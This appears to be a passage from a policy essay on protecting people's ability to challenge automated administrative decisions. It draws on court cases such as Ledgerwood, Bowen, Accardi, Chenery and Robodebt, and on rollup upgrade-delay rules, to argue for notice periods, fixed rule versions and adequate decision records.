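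Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the department argued the change was urgent because Griffen's ruling had left it unable to assess new applicants or reassess the people it already served. It also argued that its federal approval for the programme required the algorithm. Griffen accepted neither argument. The official who had signed the justification could give no facts showing imminent peril, and nobody testified to having asked federal officials whether another method would be acceptable. Griffen called the situation a "manufactured emergency", blocked the new rule and held the department in contempt.

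The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019, by five votes to two. Justice Shawn Womack wrote for the majority that a judge can punish only a breach of an order's express terms. Griffen's order had required the rule to be properly promulgated, and the majority held that the emergency procedure was a proper way to do so. The department had given written reasons and obtained legislators' approval, as that procedure required. Chief Justice Kemp (2019), dissenting in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, thought the real question was whether the department should have used the emergency procedure at all.

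The majority never decided whether the emergency was genuine, because a permanent rule had replaced the emergency one by then. For the same reason, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the appeal against the permanent ban as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The litigation is therefore weaker authority than it seems for treating an algorithm as a rule. The department had itself put the algorithm through a flawed rulemaking, so the parties mostly argued about the notice. An agency that bought similar software and called it an IT project could more easily argue that the software was not a rule.

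The department made the permanent rule properly, with public comments and five hearings around the state, and the rule still allowed the algorithm. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, less than five months after imposing it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Notice and comment let recipients object, but only to the department that wanted the change, and they needed a judge to hold a change back.

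### How long the delay must be

An agency that announces a change should leave enough time for someone to get a ruling on it before it takes effect. The ruling can be an interim one, which suspends the change until a full hearing. The minimum delay depends on how long three steps take:

delay > time to learn of the change + time to prepare an objection + time to obtain an interim ruling

Suppose the housing-benefit agency announces on 1 March that it will count self-employed people's income differently in 30 days. A housing adviser hears of it 10 days later and needs another 21 days to find affected clients and prepare an objection, so she files on 1 April. The tribunal takes 14 days and suspends the change on 15 April, 45 days after the announcement. But the new method took effect on 31 March. The 30-day delay was 15 days too short, and in those 15 days the agency refused about 1,000 people,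 whose files it must now check again.

The Arkansas case suggests that 14 days for an interim ruling is realistic when a judge treats the matter as urgent, since Griffen issued his written order 12 days after the claimants sued. The claimants took much longer to learn about the change, and did not sue in state court until almost thirteen months after the algorithm took effect. Some recipients had gone to federal court earlier. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that a judge there had also found the department's notice inadequate, but that ruling came ten months after the switch. No reasonable delay could have covered such a gap, so the delay should start only when the agency publishes a notice that identifies the change and the people it is likely to affect.

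An objection may also be dismissed as premature. The Arkansas department argued that the claims were speculative because they depended on future cuts, and it lost partly because it had already cut the claimants' hours. Someone who objects before a change takes effect cannot yet show such a cut. The agency's rules should therefore let people object as soon as the notice appears.

If 45 days is too long, the agency can reduce the time objectors need to find out about the change and gather evidence. It could email the notice to every local advice centre and publish the results of running last month's applications under both the old rule and the new one.

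| Step | Days at present | Days with direct notice and published test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn of the change | 10 | 2 |
| Prepare an objection | 21 | 12 |
| Obtain an interim ruling | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 45 | 28 |

A 30-day delay would then be just enough. A single successful objection within that time suspends the change for everybody, so not everyone has to object. The figures should still allow for months when the tribunal is slow. If it takes 25 days in August, the total is 39 days, and a change announced that month would take effect nine days too early.

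Delay can also harm applicants. If the agency finds that its software misreads shared custody, waiting 45 days to correct it would mean 45 more days of wrong refusals. Corrections that only help applicants should take effect at once. But many changes help some people and hurt others, as the algorithm did in Arkansas, and the agency should announce those in advance even if more people gain than lose.

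### A waiting period written in code

In some blockchain systems, a program enforces a similar rule. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, and it can process only a few dozen transactions a second. A rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum in batches. Users' deposits stay in contracts, programs on Ethereum that pay out money according to those results.

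In an optimistic rollup, a posted result stands unless someone proves it wrong during a challenge period, typically about a week. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) explains how operators can still keep control. Users usually deal with a contract at a fixed address, which passes their requests to a second contract containing the rules. Whoever holds the upgrade key can replace the second contract without changing the address.

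An operator who can change the dispute rules instantly can defeat any dispute. Suppose users have a week to challenge a result, and the operator posts one that gives a user's deposit to someone else. The user submits a valid proof of the error on the third day. On the fourth day the operator installs a contract that rejects such proofs, and the false result becomes final. The week-long challenge period didn't protect the user because the operator could change the rules during it.

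Ishmaev and colleagues examined data on 129 projects and found that about 86% allowed instant upgrades, which give users no time to leave first. In about half, the people who control the posting of results could freeze withdrawals. These figures describe what operators could do, and most operators may never do it.

Operators have used their power to change rules quickly for reasons that many users would support. After a theft from a service that ran on the Blast rollup, which held over $3 billion, Blast's operators quickly changed a contract to block the attacker. Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits (2024), in *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups*, call this well-intentioned but point out that nothing protected other users from an equally rapid change. They want users to be able to force a withdrawal, without the operator's help, in less time than any upgrade takes to come into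 effect. They add that operators must also follow a secure upgrade process, whoever makes the decision.

*The Risk Rosette Framework*, from the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT, defines the exit window as the upgrade delay minus the time needed to withdraw. This is how long users have to start withdrawing if they want their money out before an upgrade takes effect. A rollup that announces upgrades 12 days ahead but takes 7 days to release money has an exit window of 5 days. The window counts as zero if the operator could block withdrawals by refusing to process them.

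L2BEAT rates an exit window of at least 30 days green, one of 7 to 30 days yellow and anything shorter red. These ratings cover regular upgrades, and the site adds a warning if a security council, a committee with emergency powers, can upgrade the contracts instantly. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* uses the same thresholds to grade a rollup's maturity. Stage 1 requires a 7-day window for upgrades that don't come from the security council, and Stage 2 requires 30 days.

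At the housing agency, a 30-day delay minus 14 days for the tribunal's ruling leaves applicants and their advisers 16 days to learn of a change and prepare an objection. They need 31 days, so they are again 15 days short.

L2BEAT also sets the minimum challenge period by adding up the time allowed for each step. Its *Stage 1 update*, published in April 2026, lowered the Stage 1 minimum from 7 days to 5. One day allows for overcoming an attacker who pays to keep a proof off Ethereum, and four allow for network failures. The worst such failure in Ethereum's history had lasted about 12 hours, so the four days include a large margin. Stage 2 still requires 7 days because it must also allow for an attack by a majority of the computers that run Ethereum.

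A shorter challenge period helps people leave but gives them less time to dispute a false result. Base, a rollup, scheduled a cut in this period from 7 days to 5 for one kind of withdrawal in June 2026. If its upgrade delay stayed the same, users making such withdrawals would have two more days to leave before an upgrade but two fewer to catch a mistake.

Even a period written in code can shrink by accident. Arbitrum One, another rollup, had a challenge period of 6 days and 8 hours when the minimum was still 7 days. According to L2BEAT, its settings assumed that Ethereum added a block every 13 seconds, but the interval had since dropped to 12. An agency that counts its delay in "processing cycles" could similarly shorten it by running the cycles more often.

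### Where the comparison fails

A rollup user who dislikes an upgrade can move her money elsewhere, though the upgrade still applies to everyone who stays. Benefit claimants have no other agency to pay their rent, so they can protect themselves only by contesting the decision. A 30-day exit window would warn them of a change without giving them a remedy.

The analogy fits private lenders better. A customer who objects to new terms may be able to move her loan, although she gains little if every other lender buys the same score. Leaving a blockchain can also be hard. IPTF, an Ethereum group that advises institutions on privacy, warns that transaction fees rise sharply when many users leave at once, and that users who hold none of the currency needed to pay those fees cannot leave. It also notes that institutions dealing with one another may accept the risk of sudden upgrades because they can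 go to court. A benefit claimant can't leave, so she depends on the courts even more than those institutions do.

The disputes also differ, because a contract can check a mathematical proof that a balance is wrong but can't determine whether a new way of counting self-employed income is reasonable. The agency can still copy the order of events by making the change take effect only after people have had time to get a ruling. It could enforce this with a release check that compares the date of the notice with the date the change takes effect.

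### Changes that can't wait

Some changes are too urgent for a 45-day delay. If the agency's software starts paying benefits into strangers' bank accounts by mistake, someone must be able to stop it the same day. But if the agency decides for itself what is urgent, it can avoid the delay whenever it likes.

Arkansas requires written reasons and legislators' approval for an emergency rule, and limits the rule to 120 days. These conditions did little to restrain the department. Legislators approved its rule within days. A rule adopted on 18 May could have lasted until 15 September, and the department expected its permanent rule to take effect that month, so it might have used the algorithm with almost no interruption. A time limit keeps an emergency rule from becoming permanent through neglect, but doesn't prevent an agency from adopting one when there is no emergency.

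The department did have a backlog. By October 2018, almost 2,400 applications were waiting, and more than 2,800 people already in the programme were overdue for an annual assessment. Some of those applicants presumably needed care. But the claimants' lawyer argued that nurses could have gone back to setting the hours, as they had before 2016. The department had also known about the problem with its notice since at least the start of the lawsuit, 16 months before the ban.

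Someone outside the agency should decide whether a change is urgent. The housing agency could ask a duty judge at the tribunal, who would ask what harm will occur before the ordinary delay ends, what evidence there is, and whether a smaller change would prevent that harm. If the agency caused the emergency by breaking the rules on notice, the judge could still allow a temporary measure, preferably one that did not change existing payments.

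L2BEAT sets similar limits on security councils. Under Stage 1, a council needs at least eight members from different organisations, and three-quarters of them must agree before it acts. Under Stage 2, it may step in only for errors that can be detected on the blockchain, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. An agency will rarely have such clear evidence, but it could list some triggers in advance, such as payments to accounts that don't match the applicant's name.

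An urgent change should expire after 45 days, the time an ordinary change takes. The agency would publish the ordinary notice on the day it made the urgent change, and the tribunal or another outside body would decide within those 45 days whether the change could continue. If that body rejected the change, the old rule would return and the agency would reconsider the case of everyone it had refused under the temporary rule. Without this last step, the agency could keep whatever it had saved through a change it should not have made.

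An operator should never use the urgent route to remove or weaken a challenge rule, because applicants might then be unable to contest the emergency measure. Suppose the agency's appeals website starts leaking personal data. The agency may have to close the site at once, but it can take appeals by phone and pause the 30-day appeal deadline until the site reopens. It does not need emergency power to pause the deadline, because the pause only helps applicants.

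### A flood of machine-written appeals

The hardest emergency to handle may be a sudden surge in appeals. Suppose someone releases a free program that writes and files housing appeals, and a tribunal that normally receives 120 a month receives 6,000 in a week. At its usual pace, it would need more than four years to hear them. The director asks for emergency power to cut the deadline to 10 days, charge a £20 fee and let software reject weak appeals.

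The duty judge should refuse all three changes, because each would make it harder for people who had nothing to do with the flood of appeals to challenge a decision. It may be enough for the tribunal to match each appeal to a refusal and combine duplicates. The agency refuses 2,000 people a month and they have 30 days to appeal, so no more than about 2,000 refusals are open to appeal at any time. Matching and combining would therefore remove at least 4,000 of the 6,000 appeals without denying any eligible applicant a hearing.

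The remaining 2,000 appeals might all be justified, since only 6% of refused applicants used to appeal and the program may have helped people who found the form too difficult. Landau and colleagues treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flawed system. The tribunal could test this by hearing 100 of the appeals, chosen at random, which would take less than a month. If about 40 succeed, as before, the agency has been wrongly refusing hundreds of people a month and should correct its software. If only two succeed, most of the appeals are weak, but about 40 of the 2,000 appellants are still owed rent money.

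Many of the appeals may raise the same point, because the same program wrote them. The tribunal could decide one first and apply the answer to the others. It could also use software to move urgent cases, such as appeals from people facing eviction, to the front of the queue, as long as the software can't reject anyone.

Rollup designers face a related problem. If anyone can dispute a result, someone could file false disputes just to cause delay. L2BEAT gives a rollup its best rating for checking results only if anyone can file a challenge and such delays are reasonably limited. Some rollups require participants to put down a deposit, which they lose if they act dishonestly. That may suit people with money to invest, but a deposit would deter someone who can't pay her rent, much as fees deterred people from bringing claims to Britain's employment tribunals.

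If the flood continues, the agency may need a permanent change, such as a form that asks applicants to identify the fact they dispute. It should propose the change in the ordinary way, with outside consent, because some applicants will find the form harder to complete. The program's users may also send thousands of machine-written comments. The agency can group identical comments and answer them together, since it has to respond to the arguments rather than count the comments as votes.

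## Protecting challenges already under way

A notice period gives people time to oppose a rule before it takes effect, but it does little for an applicant who is already waiting for a hearing. An operator that expects to lose can change the standard the reviewer will apply to her case, or move the case to a forum it prefers. It can also give in to her and keep refusing other applicants for the same reason.

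### Changing the standard for past decisions

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, reimburses hospitals for their costs within limits set by the Secretary of Health and Human Services. In 1981 the Secretary stopped counting the wages that federal hospitals paid when adjusting those limits for local wages. Hospitals in Washington, D.C. sued, and in April 1983 a federal judge struck down the change because the department had adopted it without notice or public comment.

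The department didn't appeal, and it paid the hospitals under the old method. In November 1984, after taking comments, it reissued the 1981 rule, backdated it to July 1981 and began recovering the money. Seven hospitals had to return more than $2 million.

In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held a backdated rule on Medicare payments to hospitals invalid. An agency can make rules only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and the Court held that a general power to make rules doesn't include the power to make retroactive ones unless Congress expressly says so. The Medicare Act did allow "retroactive corrective adjustments", but the Court read this as permission to correct an individual hospital's payments, not to change the payment method for all hospitals.

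The department also argued that the hospitals had known about the new method since 1981, so backdating it was fair. The majority opinion left that argument open, but Justice Scalia, concurring, rejected it. He agreed with the court below that if an agency could reissue and backdate any rule it lost in court, it could ignore the required procedure without consequence. His reasoning seems right, and it applies well beyond hospitals. If such backdating were allowed, the housing-benefit agency could lose a case because it had changed its income rules without notice, then give notice late, backdate the rules and take the claimant's money back.

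*Bowen* sets a default that a legislature can override. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the Medicare statute now permits a retroactive change if the Secretary finds that the change is necessary to comply with the statute or that failing to backdate it would be contrary to the public interest.

Scalia also distinguished backdating from what he called "secondary" retroactivity, where a new rule changes only the future consequences of past acts. The department could have applied its new formula to later costs, even if hospitals had signed long-term labour contracts in reliance on the old one. Likewise, the housing agency may start counting a self-employed woman's income differently in June, even though she chose her work under the old rules, but it may not use the new method to defend its March refusal.

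### When a parliament decides its government's own case

In 1972 the businessman Stratis Andreadis agreed with Greece's military government to build an oil refinery near Athens. After democracy returned, the new government ended the contract, and his company, Stran, sued for the money it had spent. The state insisted that the dispute should go to arbitration. In 1984 the arbitrators awarded Stran about $16 million, plus smaller sums in drachmas and francs. The state then argued in two courts that the arbitrators had never had jurisdiction, and lost in both.

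Greece's final appeal against Stran's arbitration award was due for hearing on 4 May 1987, and the judge who prepared the case had advised dismissing it. The state obtained a postponement because a bill was before Parliament. The law took effect on 25 May, a week before the new hearing date. It dealt mainly with an oil and gas concession, but one article cancelled the arbitration clauses in contracts like Stran's, voided the awards, declared the claims out of time and ended any pending proceedings. Greece's highest civil court refused to apply the last of these provisions but annulled the award under the others.

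In *Stran Greek Refineries and Stratis Andreadis v. Greece* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a democratic state may end a dictatorship's contracts. But it held that Greece had denied Stran a fair trial by passing a law that ensured the state would win its own case. It also found that Greece had violated Stran's property rights and held that the company was entitled to the sums the arbitrators had awarded.

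The French case involved less money per person but many more people. Under a 1953 agreement, social-security staff in Alsace-Moselle received a special allowance worth 12 points on their pay scale. Their employers reduced it to 6 points in 1963 and 3.95 in 1974. Staff sued for the difference, and on 13 October 1993 an appeal court that was rehearing some of the cases more than doubled the allowance. Within weeks the government added a clause to a public-health bill that fixed the allowance at 3.95 points from December 1983. The clause did not apply to anyone who already had a final judgment, but everyone whose case was still pending lost.

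In *Zielinski and Pradal and Gonzalez and Others v. France* (1999), the French government defended a law affecting pending cases by arguing that courts had reached conflicting decisions and that about 5,000 of the 9,000 social-security staff had sued, which could cost their offices some 350 million francs. The European Court of Human Rights held that only "compelling grounds of the general interest" can justify a law designed to influence a pending case. It noted that lower courts often disagree and that France had a higher court to resolve such conflicts. The financial risk was not enough by itself, especially since the government hadn't shown how the 350 million francs compared with the offices' total costs.

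The test leaves some room for retroactive laws. The judges distinguished an earlier British case about building societies, in which Parliament had restored its original intention after a drafting flaw frustrated it. The ruling did not end the practice in France. A later summary, *Zielinski v France* (2011), lists about 40 other cases in which French laws settled pending disputes without a compelling justification. Many people therefore had to go through the French courts and then to Strasbourg to show that they should have had a fair hearing.

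If a parliament needs a compelling reason to decide a case involving its own government, an agency director should need at least as good a reason to do the same for her agency. Saving money on claims she expects to lose is not a good enough reason.

### Changing who hears the case, or how

Joseph Accardi, an Italian, entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without inspection. He accepted that he was deportable but asked the government to suspend his deportation. Under the Attorney General's regulations, the Board of Immigration Appeals had to use its own judgement in such cases. In October 1952, before the board had decided, the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". Accardi alleged that the board's members had received a confidential list of 100 names, including his. The board refused his request in April 1953.

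In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the majority held that a man facing deportation was entitled to try to prove that the Attorney General had dictated the Board of Immigration Appeals' decision against him, and to a new hearing before the board if he succeeded. The Attorney General had delegated his discretion to the board by regulation, and could not sidestep it or dictate its decisions "as long as the regulations remain operative". Under the wider principle, which lawyers call the *Accardi* doctrine, an agency must follow its own rules, even those it had no duty to make.

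Four justices dissented. Justice Jackson objected that the board was the Attorney General's own creation and its members answered only to him, so it made little sense to protect its judgement from his. That was a real weakness, though it could equally be a reason for courts to watch the board more closely. The ruling didn't ultimately help Accardi. After a full hearing, a trial judge found that nobody had dictated the board's decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955 (*Shaughnessy v. Accardi*).

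The doctrine's main gap is that an agency can amend its rules instead of breaking them. The Attorney General could have replaced the regulations with ones that let him decide every case himself. Under *Accardi*, he would still have had to do so through a published change that applied to everyone, not a private list. Similarly, the housing agency's director can't tell the reviewer how to decide a pending appeal, but the doctrine alone doesn't stop her from abolishing the reviewer.

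In February 2026 the US Justice Department tried to amend the rules of the same board. Its interim rule would have cut the time for most appeals from 30 days to 10 and had the board dismiss most of them summarily. Late on Sunday 8 March, the day before the rule was to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia vacated its main provisions in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Toss Immigrant Appeals Blocked by Federal Judge* (2026) reports that he found the department had not met the requirements for public comment.

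The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* reports that the head of the immigration courts confirmed on 13 March that the deadline was still 30 days. Sury (2026), in *New BIA Procedural Rules*, told immigration lawyers that other parts of the rule were still in force in June. A ruling based on missing comments also only delays the rule, because the department can take comments and try again.

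Private companies can amend their terms far more easily. Ticketmaster changed its terms to send disputes to New Era ADR, a new arbitration company that offered to reduce its clients' risk from mass arbitration, in which thousands of customers bring claims at once. Customers then sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, for monopolistic conduct. As the law firm Perkins Coie recounts, Ticketmaster asked the court to send their claims to New Era under the amended terms. Those terms covered existing claims, so customers would have had to pursue their complaints under different rules from those in force when they bought their tickets.

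In the Ninth Circuit's *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the agreement. MSK's *Heckman v. Live Nation* lists four features of New Era's rules that the judges considered unfair:

- New Era could decide a few test cases and apply the results to customers who had taken no part in them and might never learn what they said.
- Customers had little chance to obtain evidence from the company.
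- The rules for choosing arbitrators were unfair.
- The right of appeal was limited.

The agreement also had New Era's arbitrator decide whether the agreement itself was valid. Goodwin's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Mass Arbitration Agreement as Unenforceable under California Law* (2024) reports that the judges struck down that clause too.

The objection to test cases matters for the housing tribunal, which might use them to handle many similar appeals. The tribunal should publish each test ruling and let every other appellant argue that her case is different before it applies the ruling to her.

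*Heckman* gives customers less protection than the result suggests. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024), written by lawyers who defend companies, calls the decision flawed and says it rests on features specific to New Era's rules. Those lawyers have an interest in reading the decision narrowly, but their narrow reading is probably right. The judges applied California's law on unfair contracts, and a company that imposed a fairer procedure on existing claims might well succeed. A lender's customers would be safer if their contracts said that the dispute rules in force when the lender made a decision govern any challenge to it.

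### Settling the case and keeping the rule

From 2015, Australia's welfare department used a method later known as Robodebt to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the average as real earnings unless the person could prove otherwise. A student might earn A$13,000 in six months of work, then stop working and claim benefits for the other six. The software would average her income to A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to owe money for the months when she had truthfully reported no income.

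Some people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and other members reached the same view. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the department accepted the result in the individual case and did not appeal. The tribunal published second-tier rulings but not ordinary first-tier rulings on benefits, so without an appeal there was no public decision on whether the method was lawful. People who received debts later had no way of knowing that others had successfully challenged the same method. The department kept using averages for more than two years after Carney's ruling.

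Suing didn't immediately help either. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, officials recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero, which left the court with no dispute to decide. Deanna Amato also sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt it had claimed from her was not valid.

By then the department had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Under a settlement that the Federal Court of Australia approved in 2021, the government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the Royal Commission revealed evidence of what officials had known.

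Officials could keep using the method without changing any appeal rule, because each person who won got a proper remedy and most people never appealed. Anyone outside the department would have found it difficult to object to any single step, since an agency may reasonably decide not to appeal a small case, and a claimant who receives her money has usually got what she wanted. The harm came from the department treating each defeat as if it concerned only one person.

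### Fixing the versions at the date of decision

The agency can counter the first two moves by recording, when it decides a case, which version of the decision rule it applied and which version of the challenge rule was in force. Both versions continue to apply to that decision until the dispute is over. The reviewer then judges whether the refusal was right under the March decision rule, and the applicant's deadline, fee and forum and the reviewer's powers stay as they were in March.

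Legislatures already do something similar. When Congress replaced the immigration law of 1917 with a stricter one in 1952, it included a savings clause, which kept the old law in force for pending applications. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Accardi, who had applied in 1948, was therefore still entitled to the milder test. Even when the department tried to shorten immigration appeals in 2026, the 10-day limit was to apply only to decisions issued on or after 9 March, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (2026).

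Fixing which version of a rule applies does not make that version lawful. If the March rule breached the benefits statute, the tribunal should reverse the refusal on that ground, even if the agency applied the rule correctly. If the agency lawfully lowers the income limit from June, the new limit applies to the woman's payments from then on, and the March rule applies only to her claim for the earlier months.

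Later changes should apply to a pending case if they help the applicant, but "help" needs some care:

- If the change corrects a mistake, such as software that misread shared custody, she should benefit from the date of her refusal.
- If the change is a more generous policy, such as a higher income limit from April, she should benefit from April. Otherwise people with a pending appeal would receive money for February and March that equally poor applicants could not get.
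- If the agency extends the time to appeal, everyone whose time is still running should get the extension.

Some changes to the challenge rules are trades, such as a shorter deadline in return for a quicker ruling. An applicant who has already appealed might prefer the new procedure because she needs the money quickly. The agency can let her choose between the old rules and the new ones, as long as she doesn't combine parts of both, but it shouldn't decide for her that the trade is worthwhile. If she doesn't choose, the old rules apply.

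The agency will have to run more than one version of its decision rules at a time, which costs money and can confuse staff. This is a good reason to change the rules less often. If the agency updates them every three months and appeals take up to nine, a reviewer will need to know roughly four versions, which seems manageable, but with nightly updates there would be more than 270.

### A deadline cut on day 20

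Suppose the agency refuses the woman's claim on 1 March, and the letter gives her 30 days to appeal, until 31 March. On 21 March, day 20, a new limit of 14 days takes effect. The agency has given proper notice of the change and obtained outside consent, so the new limit itself is valid. She has spent the three weeks collecting proof that her partner has moved out, and she has not yet filed her appeal.

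If the new limit applies to her, her time ran out on 15 March, six days before the rule existed. The agency could cause this by accident. Many programs would calculate a deadline by adding the current limit to the decision date, so changing one setting from 30 days to 14 would move the deadline for every open case.

| Date of refusal | Deadline if the 14-day limit applies to everyone | Deadline with the challenge rule fixed at refusal |
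| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | 15 March, already past | 31 March |
| 10 March | 24 March, three days after the change | 9 April |
| 22 March | 5 April | 5 April |

With 2,000 refusals a month, a little over 1,000 people would be in the position of the woman refused on 1 March. If 30 of them were still going to appeal, and the usual 40% won, 12 people would lose housing benefit because of a deadline that had already passed when the rule setting it was introduced. Anyone who had appealed on day 18, within the old time limit, might also have her appeal rejected as late.

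Applying the rule in force on the date of refusal is easier to explain, because the deadline in each letter remains correct. If the agency instead tried to be fair by giving everyone 14 days from the change, the woman would have until 4 April, four days after the deadline in her letter. Someone refused on 20 March would also have until 4 April, although the deadline in their letter was 19 April.

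The simplest way to protect an appeal deadline is to calculate it once, on the day of the refusal, and store the date. The appeals software should read that date and never recalculate it from the current setting. A later extension may postpone the deadline, but the software should reject any change that brings it forward. The record also needs both version numbers, so the protection depends on how the agency stores its versions.

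Each applicant can rely on the deadline in her own letter. The result may look odd, because an applicant refused on 22 March would have a deadline four days before that of someone refused on 10 March.

The same rule protects her from a change of forum. If the agency moves appeals to its own internal unit on day 20, her appeal still goes to the tribunal. If the legislature abolishes the tribunal, the case should go to a body that is at least as independent and can give the same remedies.

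### Making one lost case count for others

Keeping versions fixed would not have stopped Robodebt, because the department used the same method throughout. In such cases, an agency should be required, within 28 days of an adverse ruling, either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position.

Many of the agency's defeats concern only one person. For example, if the tribunal believes an applicant whom the agency disbelieved, there may be no other refusal to correct. The tribunal, not the agency, should state in the ruling whether the fault could affect other people, because the agency has a financial reason to say that it couldn't. The tribunal should do the same when the agency abandons a refusal after an appeal or pays the applicant to settle. Otherwise the agency could avoid a general ruling by giving in to anyone with a strong case, much as the Australian department did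 when it reduced Masterton's debt to zero. An applicant could still accept a settlement without closing the question she raised.

Suppose the tribunal finds that the agency refused the woman because its software kept counting a former partner's wages after she had reported the separation. The agency would then:

1. publish the ruling without her name and send it to advice centres;
2. stop issuing refusals on that ground unless an official has checked the household;
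3. search its decision records for refusals made under the same rule version where the applicant had reported a separation;
4. reopen those cases itself, even if the time to appeal has passed, and pay anyone it wrongly refused.

If the search finds 900 refusals in a year and each takes 20 minutes to check, one official would need 300 hours, or about eight weeks, to check them all. The agency can check 100 at random first if it doubts that the problem is common. If 35 of those are wrong, it should expect about 315 wrong refusals among the 900, and it has to check the other 800 to identify everyone who was wrongly refused.

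If the agency appeals instead, requiring the second step may be unreasonable, because the agency may turn out to be right. The tribunal can decide whether the agency must stop using the disputed method in the meantime. While the appeal is pending, the agency should at least tell each person it refuses by that method that the method is under challenge, and keep a list of these people so that it knows whom to pay if it loses again.

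A reopened case should only improve the person's position. If officials could use the review to reclaim old payments, applicants would have reason to fear each other's appeals, and an adviser might hesitate to bring a strong case if it exposed hundreds of other families to new debts. An official who finds an overpayment during the review can correct future payments, but should not reclaim past ones unless there was fraud.

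## Keeping the records a challenge depends on

Even if the housing agency promises to judge a March refusal by the rule that applied in March, someone may delete the log, edit the file or come up with a stronger reason for refusing the woman before her appeal reaches the tribunal in September.

### Holding the operator to the reasons it gave

The leading American rule on reasons given after a decision comes from a dispute about shares. Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of a utility company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under the last plan. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on the condition that the managers received no more for these shares than what they had paid plus 4% interest.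 It said it was applying principles the courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had based its order on a principle it attributed to the courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that the courts had laid down no such principle. The SEC also defended its order in court by citing its long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation they control. The majority refused to uphold the order on that ground because the SEC hadn't relied on it when it made the order. Congress had entrusted that judgement to the SEC, so judges could not make it on the SEC's behalf. They also could not review an order without knowing what it was based on.

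Justice Black complained in dissent that the Court was only making the SEC use more words, and he had a point. The SEC rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in the 1947 sequel, *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. The rule gives people a decision they can argue with, though they may still lose.

American courts are less strict with Congress and lower courts. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may uphold a correct decision even if the lower court's reasoning was wrong.

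The rule mattered a great deal in 2020. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that protected about 700,000 people from deportation, because she had concluded that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found fault with that explanation, her successor issued a memorandum adding that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that immigration relief of this kind should come from Congress.

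In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal.* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority said that the department could either explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision, with new reasons and the procedure that a new decision requires. The department's next head had expressly left the old decision in place, so her new reasons didn't count. Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule against late reasons should restrain only lawyers arguing in court, not the head of the department. The majority answered that late reasons are a problem whoever gives them, because people challenging a decision would have to respond to reasons that kept changing.

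English courts are wary of late reasons too. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, a homelessness case from the 1990s, the Court of Appeal refused to let a council officer replace the reasons in the decision letter with different ones. British benefits tribunals instead decide the claim afresh and may consider points that neither side raised. But they must decide it on the circumstances at the date of the original decision, so they also need records from that date.

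Suppose the agency refused the woman in March because of her former partner's wages, and in September it argues that she also failed a residence test. To rely on residence, the agency should issue a new decision with its own reasons and a new 30-day period to appeal. The tribunal can enforce this only if it has a record made in March of why the agency refused her.

### What a decision record has to contain

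Operators often keep the evidence and the outcome but lose the step between them. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asks what a record must preserve about that step, and starts from four things a reader should be able to do with it:

- explain why the decision came out as it did;
- see what the outcome may and may not be relied on for;
- work the decision out again, or see why that isn't possible;
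- challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. A question earns its place if a record that answered the other nine would still leave the reader unable to do one of the four things. The woman's record could answer them like this:

| Question | A possible answer for the March refusal |
| --- | --- |
| What did someone assert, and who? | The applicant claimed housing benefit as the only adult in her home |
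| Why was the matter unsettled? | Her form said her partner had left, but the agency's file still listed him |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The form, the old household entry and his wages for January and February |
| Who or what decided? | The software, on the authority of the head of claims |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Income limit, version 14; his wages put the household above it |
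| What was the outcome, and for how long? | Refusal from 1 March, until she applies again |
| What does the outcome not establish? | That she lied about the separation |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | That he lives with her |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | Yes, with version 14 and the stored inputs |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | At the tribunal by 31 March, for example because a fact about the household is wrong |

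A reviewer who read this record would find the mistake quickly, because the second answer shows that the agency had conflicting information and the fifth shows which version it believed. The seventh answer protects her elsewhere, because a landlord or another agency might otherwise take "refused" to mean "dishonest".

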